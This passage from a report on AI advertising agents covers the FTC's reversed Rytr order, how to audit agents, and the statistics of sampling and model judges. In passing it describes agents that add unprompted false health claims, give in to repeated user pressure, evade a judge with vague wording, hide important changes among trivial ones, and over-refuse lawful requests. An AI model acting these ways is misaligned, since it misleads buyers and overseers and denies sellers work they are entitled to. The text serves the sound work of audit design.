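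The ban didn't last. In July 2025 the White House told the FTC to reconsider orders that burdened AI innovation, and the agency later set this one aside by a vote of 2–0. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners listed three situations in which a supplier may be liable for a customer's deception:

- The supplier provides deceptive marketing material.
- The product is inherently deceptive.
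- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break the law.

The commissioners found that the original complaint described none of these. It didn't allege that Rytr itself had created deceptive marketing or that anyone had published a fake review. The tool also had honest uses, such as drafting a review for a real customer to edit. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, had argued in dissent that the theory would also condemn the makers of pencils and printers. The commissioners rejected the unfairness charge too, because the complaint hadn't shown that the tool was likely to cause substantial injury.

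Some marketing agents are less like neutral writing tools than Rytr's product was. If a seller asks for an advertisement for a capsule and the agent adds the claim "reverses diabetes" without prompting, the FTC could argue that the agent's supplier provided deceptive material. If the agent also publishes the advertisement, the supplier may have a record that it ran, which would fill one of the gaps in the case against Rytr.

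An audit could also give a supplier reason to know about a problem. If a supplier learns from an audit that its agent writes disease claims for 5% of supplement sellers, and keeps selling the agent unchanged, the audit report could become evidence against it. The safer course is still to audit, fix what the audit finds and keep a record of the repair, though a cautious lawyer might advise against auditing. Ignorance is a poor defense if complaints and published advertisements already reveal the problem.

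The Rytr decision reflects two commissioners' views of one complaint, and a court or a later commission might see a similar case differently. It does not protect advertisers. When the FTC announced the decision, it said it would continue to act against those who use AI to break the law.

### Designing the audit

The operator should test the whole system, including its standing instructions, document library and image tools, in a copy that can't publish anything. A language model that passes on its own may fail once the operator connects it to an image model that tends to draw glucose meters. The operator should keep the test requests out of the agent's training data and replace any that leak into it.

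**Paired requests** have the same words and different facts, like the training pairs, but use new products and claims. An agent that writes both advertisements in a pair or refuses both has ignored the facts. The pairs should include cases where only the dose or the study population changes.

Requests for implied claims avoid obvious words such as "cure". One might ask for the phrase "retire your test strips", another for a mild headline aimed at people who search for diabetes drugs, and a third for a citation to a study with a disease in its title.

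To test images, the auditor asks the agent for lawful copy and then examines the picture it puts beside the text. The auditor should watch finished videos with sound, since a cheerful scene can distract viewers from a risk statement that looks fine in the script.

**Repeated pressure.** The seller rejects the agent's rewrite, claims to be a doctor and asks again. A test with a single message can badly underestimate this problem. In the large experiment on false medical claims described earlier, models abandoned a correct answer 7.0% of the time after a user objected. If three objections each had that chance of succeeding, independently of one another, the agent would give in during about a fifth of conversations:

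1 − 0.93³ ≈ 0.20

The auditor draws published advertisements at random and saves them as viewers see them, because a platform may have edited them after the agent finished. These advertisements also come from real requests, which are messier than invented ones. For example, a seller may upload the wrong label or paste in three years of old slogans.

The auditor should report four results separately, because a bad agent can do well on any one of them.

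| Measure | What to count | How a bad agent could score well |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | Advertisements with an unlawful or unsupported net impression | Refuse every request |
| Over-refusals | Lawful requests that the agent declined, or lawful claims that it removed | Write whatever the seller asks |
| Rewrite quality | Rewrites that are lawful, readable and keep what the seller can truthfully say | Rewrite only the easy cases |
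| Disclosure of changes | Altered requests where the agent told the user about every important change | Bury the important change in a list of trivial ones |

An average score would hide which kind of mistake an agent makes. Suppose two agents each handle 90 of 100 requests correctly, and half the requests are lawful. They get the same score even if one makes all ten of its mistakes by writing unlawful claims, which endangers buyers, and the other makes all ten by refusing lawful requests, which annoys sellers.

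Tencent's study of rejected advertisements shows why audits of rewrites should measure more than compliance. Chen, Hu and colleagues also had a model judge whether each rewrite was fluent and kept the advertiser's meaning. When they gave Gemini 3 Flash lessons from earlier attempts, the share of compliant rewrites rose from 77.1% to 84.8%, but the share that was both compliant and coherent barely changed, from 74.4% to 75.2%. An auditor who measured only compliance would have reported a large improvement. As in training, an agent should get no credit for preserving an unlawful message.

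The auditor should also count minor violations, such as a missing asterisk, separately from dangerous ones, such as "you can stop taking insulin". Two qualified people should grade each serious or doubtful case without knowing which version of the agent produced it. They won't always agree. Experts in the Dutch influencer study were uncertain about roughly one in ten of the posts without clear disclosures when sorting them into hidden advertisements and ordinary posts. The auditor should report such cases as disputed rather than force them into a category.

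### What the results can prove

Suppose an auditor examines 300 independent advertisements and finds no violations. The agent could still have a violation rate of nearly 1%. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no violations in 300 advertisements is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

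At that rate, a campaign of 10,000 advertisements would contain about 100 violations. Dividing 3 by the number of clean samples approximates the highest plausible violation rate, so an operator who wants to rule out a rate above 0.1% needs about 3,000 clean samples. A small test can't rule out even a high rate. *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* sensibly tested models on both true and false clinical claims, but used only ten of each. Even a model that caught all ten false claims could plausibly miss about a quarter of such claims in general.

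The samples also have to be independent. Three hundred variants of one headline are closer to one sample than to three hundred, because if the claim is lawful in one variant, it is probably lawful in most of the others. The auditor should sample across products, sellers and weeks, and count each set of variants once.

Nobody can read 3,000 advertisements a week for long, so many operators will want a model judge to help. Suppose the agent publishes 10,000 advertisements and 2% of them violate the rules. Suppose also that the judge flags 90% of violations (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of lawful advertisements (its specificity).

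| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Lawful | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 27% of the advertisements the judge flags are violations, even though it flags 90% of unlawful advertisements and 5% of lawful ones. This is because lawful advertisements are much more common. People have to read all 670 flagged advertisements to find the 180 violations, and the 20 violations the judge misses stay online.

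The number of flags is also a poor measure of progress. If the operator retrains the agent and halves the violation rate to 1%, the judge will still flag 585 advertisements. The operator can correct for this if it knows how accurate the judge is:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For 670 flags, this gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.02, the correct 2%. But the estimate depends heavily on the specificity. If the judge passed 94% of lawful advertisements and the operator assumed 95%, the operator would estimate the violation rate at about 3.2% instead of 2%.

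The Capital One model would produce too many false alarms at these volumes. Its published scores imply a specificity of about 59%. In a campaign with 2% violations, it would flag nearly 4,200 of the 10,000 advertisements, but only 148 of those, or one in 28, would be violations. Its precision of 64% came from a test in which half of the drafts were violations. An operator comparing judges should therefore ask for sensitivity and specificity, then calculate the results at its own violation rate.

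To measure sensitivity, the operator needs advertisements that people have confirmed as violations. If the judge catches 18 of 20, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%. If it catches 180 of 200, the range narrows to roughly 85% to 93%.

People should also read a random sample of the advertisements the judge passed, because it can reveal a type of violation that the judge never catches. An agent that has learned to sell with vague wording could produce violations of this type. In the example, a sample of 300 would contain no violations slightly more than half the time, so one clean sample is weak evidence that the passed advertisements contain none.

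### Monitoring by regulators

Regulators are also starting to use AI to search for violations. The FDA announced its plan to do so in September 2025, but it doesn't appear to have published how accurate its tools are or which of its letters were prompted by an automated flag.

Rose and colleagues note that the United Kingdom's Advertising Standards Authority, the industry-funded body that enforces the advertising code, has used its Active Ad Monitoring system to check airlines' environmental claims. Their own project suggests that similar scanning could check health claims on a large scale. GPT-4 assessed 11,771 pages from hundreds of therapists' websites in nine days. An earlier spot check by the body that oversees the therapists' register covered a random 1% of registrants.

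Automated scanning makes it harder for a small seller to escape notice. But like a platform's reviewers, a regulator's software doesn't have the seller's trial report, so it can easily miss an exaggerated sleep claim. Regulators, like operators, will also get many false flags if few of the advertisements they scan are unlawful, so a person should check each flag before the regulator accuses anyone.

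An operator can scan its own published advertisements in the same way and fix problems before a regulator finds them. It should keep the approved version of each advertisement with its sources and the reviewer's name. The FDA usually allows fifteen working days to answer a warning letter, and without these records it would be hard to reconstruct in that time why an agent wrote one headline among thousands.
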